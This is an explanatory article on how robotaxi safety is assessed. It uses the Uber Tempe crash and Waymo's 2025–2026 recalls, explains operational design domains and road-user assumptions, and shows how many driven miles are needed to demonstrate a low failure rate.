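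A model's error is dangerous when the rest of the software cannot distinguish it from a correct answer. If the model reports low confidence instead, the planner can often stay safe by slowing down and waiting for a better view.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software computed in the seconds before the crash and published its findings in 2019.

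| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path |

The sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. It was travelling at about 44 mph, or 20 metres per second, so 5.6 seconds gave it roughly 110 metres. Braking at 7 m/s², the software's limit, it could have stopped in under 30 metres.

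The NTSB found that the software never labelled her as a pedestrian and never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so they were an unmodelled factor. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the positions recorded under the old one. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history, and repeatedly predicted that they would stay where they were. The changing labels were a sign that the car had encountered something unfamiliar, but the software did not use them that way.

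By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had computed that a collision was imminent. It then held back braking for one second, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking, and relied on the human operator to step in. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone as the probable cause, rather than any of these software faults. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. This finding is fair if the operator was the safeguard against an unfinished system, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no such safeguard.

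### Waymo, school buses and flooded roads

Waymo runs robotaxis in 15 US cities. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, although the remedy is usually a software update. In the three reports from December 2025 to July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause blank, so the mechanism has to be inferred from Waymo's own descriptions of the defects and its choice of remedies.

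In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early. A software feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. While waiting, a car could compute that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the path. The feature had been there for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the corrected software by 17 November.

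The model included the school bus, and the cars recognised it. They wrongly predicted what the bus would do, which is a model error, and then gave that prediction the wrong priority. Probably, the priority rule had always been unsafe but the older predictor had rarely triggered it. Neither part would have looked faulty when tested with the old version of the other. Waymo changed the rule so that not blocking the bus no longer outranks staying still, which should work even when the prediction is wrong.

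On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished the update. The query is not a finding against the company, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The rate of incidents could have fallen sharply even if most came after the fix, since the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before it and the period since then is more than five times as long. Still, the continuing incidents suggest that the fix missed some cases or that the cars also pass school buses for some other reason.

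The flood recall is simpler. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they might slow for such water but not stop.

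The software therefore modelled and detected the flood water but responded to it wrongly, for reasons that can only be inferred. It may have given too much weight to the danger of stopping on a fast road. Or its estimate of the depth may have been uncertain, and it slowed as a compromise between slowing for a puddle and stopping for a flood. If the road is flooded, a car that only slows will still enter deep water. The first explanation calls for a change to the software's priorities, and the second for a change to how it estimates depth. Waymo's interim remedy did neither, and instead barred the cars from places and weather with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy.

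### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The first construction-zone incidents happened in Phoenix. One Waymo car drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

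In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars entered freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zones. According to the report's chronology, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. Those closures had been planned in advance, so the cars' maps could in principle have contained them. For the Bay Area, Waymo lists both explanations without choosing between them.

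A closed lane is empty apart from the works, so a planner that favours distance from other vehicles and assigns little or no penalty to crossing a line of cones will rate it the best lane on the road. These incidents may therefore be an example of an optimiser steering towards a modelling error, although this is an inference that nothing in Waymo's filing confirms. Such failures would also be repeatable, since cars running the same software make the same choice at the same cones. The dates are consistent with this, as twelve of the thirteen incidents fell on two days.

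Waymo's June remedy addressed both possible causes. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it detected that it might already be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone, and changed its operations to identify planned roadworks. It began the update on 16 June, started to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

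Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer who was already critical of Waymo, counts the roadworks in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* as the third case, after school buses and floods, in which a quick fix led to further incidents and then a recall. He argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on the day of the first Phoenix incident. According to Waymo's filing, the committee first met on 20 April, nine days after that incident and one day after the next five, though engineers may have started work sooner.

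Incidents that autumn supported his criticism. Recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

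California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. A spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. The department also cited a car that appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which police vehicles hold back all the lanes behind them. Rivers reports that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder. It is not public whether the software had any representation of a traffic break. If it had none, the police cars would have looked like slow traffic with an empty space beside it.

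Waymo responded that the incursions near the roadworks had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also suspended freeway trips in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", but planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

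On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes (26E086) and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic. Rivers gives 4,488 vehicles for each, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the figure in the June filing and may have been carried over from it. Waymo called the recalls "standard steps" in validating its technology as it expands to more complex conditions, and maintains that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. As of 30 November it had no final remedy for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways.

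The June update may still have helped. The fleet had grown, the published counts don't include the number of closed lanes that the cars passed correctly, and the incidents listed in the November recall begin more than three months after freeway service resumed. But the update did not correct the cars' behaviour at every arrangement of cones, and Waymo learned this on roads where people were working. The notice for 26E086, which Wilkins quotes, describes cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This wording again covers both recognition and response, so it doesn't show which of the two failed.

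The recall for manual traffic control followed a collision, and the failure more closely resembles the one in Tempe. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped when told to. The car probably dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, though this is again an inference. The officer was in the model and the car had recognised the signal correctly, but it lacked a record of something it had already observed, as Uber's software did when it discarded earlier positions. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

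## How are assumptions about the environment chosen and written down?

Engineers usually write down what an automated system needs from its surroundings in its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is designed to operate. Waymo's interim remedy for the flood recall narrowed its cars' ODD by keeping them off some roads, but did not change how they detect or respond to water. An ODD doesn't record how often each condition occurs or how other people behave, so engineers have to state those assumptions elsewhere.

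### What an operational design domain lists

The main reference for cars is ISO 34503, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023). It groups conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, junctions, road surfaces, signs and temporary road structures. Environmental conditions are weather, particles in the air, lighting and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car itself. ISO still lists the 2023 first edition as the published version.

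A robotaxi's ODD might permit arterial roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in dry weather, rain or light fog. It might exclude snow and require the car to stay below 30 mph in fog. An ODD usually needs some conditional rules like this last one, because a speed that is safe in clear weather can be dangerous in fog, even if the fog would be harmless at a lower speed.

The designer also has to decide whether conditions missing from the list are permitted or forbidden. If they are permitted, the ODD includes a mattress sliding off a van. If they are forbidden, the robotaxi can hardly ever drive, because almost every street contains something nobody listed.

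ISO distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the car will face where it is deployed. A city that gets snow twice a year has snow in its target domain, even if the robotaxi company's ODD excludes snow. ISO treats the target domain as a requirement for the ODD to meet, but concedes that in practice no ODD will cover all of it. It therefore asks for a clear ODD boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the car crosses that boundary. This only helps if the car can detect the crossing.

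An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which a company intends its cars to drive. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains that "designed" in the definition of an ODD means "specified". So if an ODD includes light fog, other evidence is still needed to show that the cars can drive in it.

### How often each condition occurs

Two cities can have the same ODD and very different risks. Suppose a robotaxi's failure rate depends only on light and weather:

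| Condition | Failures per million miles | Share of miles in a dry city | Share of miles in a rainy city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 1 | 70% | 50% |
| Dry darkness | 2 | 20% | 15% |
| Rain | 20 | 10% | 35% |

The robotaxi fails 3.1 times per million miles in the dry city and 7.8 times in the rainy one, although every mile in both is inside its ODD. Software reliability engineers call a list of conditions with their frequencies an operational profile. In the dry city, rain accounts for a tenth of the miles but nearly two thirds of the failures, so a small error in the profile's share of rainy miles can greatly change the estimated failure rate.

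The same reasoning applies to single inputs. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. For any particular image it is either right or wrong, with no chance involved. Its probability of failure is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,p(x),$$

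where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets input $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $p(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs. All the randomness is in $p(x)$, which is a fact about the environment. An operator who moves the network to a new city changes its failure probability without altering the network at all. Pai therefore counts a careful description of $p(x)$ as a key part of defining an ODD, which goes beyond a list of permitted conditions.

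Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the network's missed signs to cause at most four failures per 10,000 flights. Because an average flight passes two of these signs, Pai halves this to two failures per 10,000 signs. If an airline's usual airports took its aircraft past eight signs per flight, the limit would be 0.5 failures per 10,000 signs, and meeting the original target would no longer be enough.

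### Permitted conditions and familiar inputs

Whether the ODD permits an input and whether the input is in-distribution are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | An arterial road on a dry afternoon | Light fog, which the company permits but hardly ever recorded |
| **Outside the ODD** | A fast road that the company closed to its cars last week | A snowstorm |

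Light fog is the most worrying of these, because the company has promised to drive in conditions that are rare in its network's training data. The company can collect more fog data or remove fog from the ODD. Software that looks for unfamiliar inputs will not flag the closed road, because the network recognises everything on it, so the car needs a map or a rule to keep it off that road.

European aviation guidance is meant to prevent the fog problem by basing the training data on the ODD. It requires the ODD of a learned component to provide "a framework for the selection, collection, and preparation of the data", as quoted in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). In a 2026 summary, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees this work, asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the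 data's quality and representativeness.

Representative data can contain too few examples of a rare condition. If one mile in 1,000 is foggy, a representative set of 100,000 images includes about 100 taken in fog, which may be too few to learn from. Developers can add fog images for training, but the error rate on that mixture will no longer match the error rate in service. They then need the operational profile to reweight the test results to realistic proportions.

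These requirements are still developing. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this proposal as the first of two steps. The second, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards those specific requirements in September.

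### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Experts usually write the operational design domain (ODD) early in a project, before they have much data. They can often give a sensible range for each condition but find it much harder to say which values of different conditions belong together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the ODD from records of the system in operation.

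The obvious way to define the assumed environment from recorded data is to use the convex hull, the tightest convex boundary around the recorded points, but this can include conditions that nobody recorded. For example, if a robotaxi's records include fast driving in clear air, slow driving in fog, and slow driving in clear air near schools, the hull also contains moderately fast driving in moderate fog, which may be dangerous.

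Christensen and colleagues instead place a smooth bump on each recorded point $x_i$, with height

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\Big),$$

so the value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the bump's width. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. The bumps combine into a single score,

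$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big).$$

A condition that scores 0.6 from one recorded point and 0.5 from another gets an overall score of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. It counts as inside the ODD if this overall score reaches a threshold.

Engineers can also supply examples that must stay outside the ODD. The algorithm finds the one with the highest score, shrinks the bump that contributes most to it, and repeats until every such example scores below a set limit. Finally, it chooses the threshold using recorded points it had held back, so that the ODD wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of future points like them. Christensen and colleagues call the points inside the ODD "in-distribution", although the label comes from engineers and does not depend on any network's training data.

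The method was tested on data for two preliminary parts of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system still in development. One part handles vertical manoeuvres and the other horizontal ones. The true ODD was known, so the results could be checked against a million test points for each part. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true ODD. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part.

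The method also rejected many conditions that it should have accepted. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of permitted points, it accepted only 59% of the permitted test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% limit applies only to new points that follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, but many of the test points were spread across the full permitted ranges, including large areas with no recorded points.

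In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical data and counted how often each method wrongly accepted points from it. The convex hull accepted 55% of them, and the new method 4.2%. Marking examples from the region as outside reduced the latter figure to 0.55%.

These are good results for describing where data exist, but they show little about which conditions are safe. If a robotaxi's records include drives through closed lanes, the method will place closed lanes inside the ODD unless somebody labels them as outside. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they did not test what happens when conditions change between recording and use. The method also merges repeated records of the same condition before it draws the boundary, so it produces an ODD but no operational profile. Engineers still have to count how often each condition occurs.

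### Known and unknown hazards

A robotaxi can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. The older standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because a working system's specification or abilities are inadequate, for example when it meets an uncommon road sign missing from its specification or an object beyond its sensors' range. ISO 21448 calls the circumstance that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition. In the Tempe crash, the triggering condition was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

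*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts scenarios within the ODD by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to find unknown hazards and then make the known ones safe.

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) gives a small example of the process. A program generates simulator layouts, such as a cluttered or narrow passage, and an automated vehicle's navigation software has to steer through them. If the software breaks a safety limit, the program flags the layout as a previously unknown hazard. Engineers then change the software and use the saved layout to show that the risk is now acceptable.

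On real roads, it is harder to tell when a hazard has been dealt with. Waymo's June update was meant to make closed freeway lanes a safe scenario, but more cars entered them in the autumn. "A closed freeway lane" covers countless arrangements of cones, signs and lorries, and software that handles some correctly can still fail at others. Engineers who define each scenario narrowly can report steady progress without reducing the overall risk by much, but they may never be able to call a broadly defined scenario safe.

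Unknown hazards are harder still, because developers can't list them. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazards meets an acceptance criterion set in advance. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, where X is derived from traffic statistics. Developers must also monitor the cars in service, partly to check their estimate of the remaining risk. The estimate depends on the operational profile, since a hazard that arises on one trip in ten adds far more risk than an equally severe one that arises on one trip in a million.

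The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current. ISO started a study of a working draft for its replacement in July 2026.

### Assumptions about other road users

An ODD can state that pedestrians will be present, but a planner also needs to know how fast they might step into the road. IEEE 2846, which IEEE (2022) published that April, covers assumptions of this kind. For each of a set of common scenarios, it lists the quantities that designers must bound. An overview by IEEE from shortly before publication includes these:

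| Scenario | What the designer must bound |
|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | How hard it can brake |
| Driving beside another vehicle | Its sideways speed and acceleration, and its driver's response time |
| Driving with a vehicle close behind | How hard it may accelerate, how weakly it may brake, and its driver's response time |
| Approaching a pedestrian who is crossing | The pedestrian's speed, how quickly they can turn, and their response time |

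The standard leaves the numbers to the designers. Three years later, IEEE (2025) published a companion document, IEEE 3321, that helps them choose values for a particular place and update them as a scenario unfolds. An amendment to the original standard, 2846a-2025, adds more scenarios and more types of road user. As of May 2026, IEEE (2026) was selling the approved draft and planned to issue the formal version that summer.

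Choosing the numbers is difficult even for a pedestrian's speed. IEEE's literature review lists an average speed of 1.93 m/s from one study of people on a crosswalk, and maximum speeds of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers and 12.4 m/s for runners. The last is about as fast as the fastest sprinter ever measured. In the four seconds that the robotaxi on the arterial road needs to stop, pedestrians moving at these speeds would cover about 8, 18 and 50 metres. A robotaxi that allowed for 12.4 m/s would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

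Even good bounds don't cover errors of perception and prediction, which IEEE's working group places outside the standard's scope. A car designed exactly to the standard could still fail to recognise a line of cones or mislabel a pedestrian.

### The minimum following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety turns bounds like these into distances. Its minimum gap for following another car is the distance the rear car needs to stop, in the worst case, minus the distance the front car needs:

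$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

The front car brakes at rate $B$ from speed $v_f$. It takes $v_f/B$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v_f/2$, so it travels $v_f^2/2B$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, accelerates at rate $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at rate $b$. It starts to brake at speed $v_r + a\rho$, so by the same calculation its braking distance is $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b$.

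Comparing stopping distances is enough if the gap keeps shrinking until the rear car has stopped. This happens when the cars start at the same speed and the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, because the rear car is then never slower than the front one.

In this example, one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, or 65.4 metres in total. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres, and the rear car needs a gap of 40.4 metres. If the front car can brake at only 6 m/s², it stops in 33.3 metres, and a gap of 32.0 metres is enough.

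A designer who assumes 6 when the true limit is 8 therefore leaves the gap 8.3 metres too short. In the worst case, the robotaxi hits the stopped car at about 8 m/s, or 18 mph. The shortfall grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 m/s it is almost 19 metres.

This overstates the danger somewhat, because the formula assumes that the robotaxi brakes gently. It could avoid the collision by braking at 4.7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², which most cars can easily do on a dry road. Assuming gentle braking leaves a margin for errors in the other numbers, but that margin shrinks on ice, where the robotaxi may not be able to brake even at 4 m/s².

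Recorded data can produce a much larger error. On the Aachen campus, Certad and colleagues observed a maximum braking of 2.01 m/s² by a vehicle ahead. With that value for $B$, the formula gives a negative number, and the rule would require no gap. The derivation doesn't hold in that case, because it assumes that the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one. But a designer who entered the recorded maximum would get no warning of this.

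### Foreseeable behaviour and acceptable risk

IEEE's definition of "reasonably foreseeable" requires a "credible or measurable" rate of occurrence but doesn't set a minimum rate. Many cars can brake at 9 m/s² on a dry road, and data from a large enough fleet will eventually show how often this happens. Taken literally, the definition would cover more behaviour as fleets drive more miles. In practice, a designer who assumes a maximum of 8 m/s² has decided that collisions caused by harder braking are rare enough to accept.

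That is a value judgement, though the word "foreseeable" makes it sound like a fact about traffic. ISO 21448 makes the judgement more explicit by defining unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". IEEE's overview presents its standard as a framework for acceptable risk, but companies vote on the text. The working group's eight voting members in May 2026 included Waymo, Zoox, Uber and Nvidia, while regulators sometimes attended as observers.

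IEEE defends such assumptions by saying that everyone who drives makes them. Human drivers don't plan for every pedestrian to leap into the road without warning, and a car that did would barely move. The argument is clearly right about sideways movement. If the robotaxi had to assume that any car in the queue could jump into the next lane instantly, it could never pass the queue at any speed.

The defence is weaker for braking. If the robotaxi assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the required gap would rise from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane in which everyone kept that distance would carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600. That would be a serious loss, but traffic would still flow. Assuming that the car ahead could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 would reduce the lane's capacity by only about a tenth. So the need for some limit doesn't settle which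 limit to choose, and the choice trades the time of everyone on the road against the safety of the people in the two cars.

Regulators have occasionally chosen some of these assumptions themselves. Besides the German limit of 10 m/s² for vehicles ahead, a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking demand by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. In January 2022, IEEE knew of no other such assumptions in regulation, which left companies to choose the other bounds.

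## How much operating experience does it take to test the assumptions?

A robotaxi company can test its assumptions about the road by driving and counting failures. The distance it has to drive depends mostly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out, and for deaths it is hundreds of millions of miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails with probability $p$ on every mile, independently of every other mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is

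$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

At any rate above $p$, a clean record of that length would be even less likely. An operator can therefore claim a rate below $p$ with confidence $C$ if a car with rate $p$ would have had at most a $1-C$ chance of such a record. Setting $e^{-pn} = 1-C$ gives

$$n = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}.$$

For 95% confidence, $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, so the operator needs $3/p$ clean miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, $n$ clean miles support a claimed rate of $3/n$. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the distance only to $4.6/p$, but supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many miles at any given confidence level.

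*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the formula to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so an automated car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Claims about injuries are much easier to test because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury are enough.

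The required distance is shortest when no failures occur. If one death occurs, it rises from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, or 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, an operator has to observe about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If a car's true death rate is 20% below the human one, it needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

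A larger improvement takes far fewer miles to demonstrate. If the car's true death rate is 80% below the human one, it has an 87% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allows at most two deaths. Fleets have also grown far beyond a hundred cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and Waymo now reports 271.3 million through June 2026. Even without Atlanta, which only the later figure includes, the increase is more than 90 million miles in six months. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds, because they asked whether a developer could demonstrate safety before releasing its cars to the public, and Waymo drove most of these miles in a service already open to the public.

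### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets much stricter targets. For a target of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers running at once about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, work through an even harder case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They allow a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, so failures come ten billion hours apart on average. Testers with one computer would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure.

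They then consider whether engineers could extrapolate from the way software improves as they remove bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one bug was removed to 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

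Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 months. Flight software and the software that steers a robotaxi handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at this speed saves no time.

### When the formula applies

These figures hold only if the system stays the same, its failures are independent, and each condition occurs as often in testing as in real use.

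Robotaxi software changes often. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which is reasonable for measuring its overall effect on safety but gives less information about the software now on the road. Suppose a company drives 30 million miles with each release. If there are no deaths with one release, the company can claim only that the release's death rate is at most 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Miles from earlier releases help only if the new release is no worse than the old ones, and the release that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses was worse in that respect.

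Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest a reason a constant rate might still be a fair approximation. If a simple safety system that doesn't use machine learning prevents most accidents, the overall rate may change little while the learned parts evolve. This would need evidence for each car design, and it wouldn't apply to failures that the safety system misses.

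Clustered failures require a longer test. If failures come in groups of $m$ on average, the groups arrive at a rate of $p/m$, so a failure-free record must be $m$ times as long to provide the same evidence about the failure rate. Waymo's thirteen closed-lane incidents in the spring of 2026 fell on three days, an average of about four per day. At that level of clustering, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 13.

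### A change in the mix of conditions

The frequency of each condition can matter even more. Let a robotaxi have one incident in 10 million ordinary miles and one in 100 construction-zone miles. If a share $q$ of its miles are in construction zones, its overall rate is

$$(1-q)\times 10^{-7} + q \times 10^{-2}.$$

| | 1 mile in 10,000 is in a construction zone | 1 mile in 1,000 is in a construction zone |
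|---|---|---|
| Incidents on ordinary roads, per million miles | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Incidents in construction zones, per million miles | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 10.1 |

The overall rate rises about ninefold, although the car is the same and 99.9% of its miles are still ordinary. A company that had measured 1.1 incidents per million miles with perfect accuracy would now be underestimating the rate by a factor of about nine.

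Road testing would be less reliable if the test routes had avoided construction zones. The car would then have a 61% chance of driving five million miles without an incident. From that record, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6 incidents per million miles, but the true rate in service would be 1.1 before the change and 10.1 after it.

If the mix of conditions changes but no condition becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the test, the overall rate can rise at most tenfold. An operator moving to a new city could therefore estimate an upper limit on its rate there by multiplying its measured rate by the largest proportional increase it expects in any condition. This limit is very cautious if the condition that becomes common is harmless, and, like reweighting, it can't account for a condition that never appeared in the test.

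### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 95% in the rule of three means that an unsafe car would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the same record. It is not the probability that the car is safe. To get that probability, an assessor needs a prior belief about the car's failure rate, which Bayes' rule combines with the test results. This usually means choosing a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Hardly anyone can justify one, and the answer depends heavily on that choice when there are few failures or none.

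Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most one hundredth of the human rate". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the less ambitious rate that the operator wants to claim. With no failures, the worst distribution puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$, where a car is unacceptable but as likely as possible to produce a clean record. After $n$ clean miles, the probability that the claim is true is at least

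$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Setting this equal to the required confidence $C$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ to a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million clean miles to reach 95%, and one who starts with 10% needs 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's figure.

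The reduction in required miles at 90% comes almost entirely from the prior belief. The assessor starts with odds of nine to one and needs nineteen to one, so the 69 million miles only have to roughly double the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from verifying a simple safety system, from simulation, and from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. That seems plausible for a shutdown system in a nuclear plant, which has many predecessors. It is harder to justify for a new kind of car, because the assessor has to be 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers before it has driven on a public road.

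The conservative method requires many more miles once deaths occur. If 43 people have died and the operator wants to claim a fatality rate 20% below the human one, the classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles and the conservative one 79 billion. The conservative figure is so much higher because the assessor's stated belief only guarantees some probability that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 43 deaths are very hard to reconcile with such a car.

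To handle a new city or a new software version, the assessor states a further belief, which is the confidence that the new death rate is no higher than the old one. Suppose the car has already driven 69 million clean miles in the first city:

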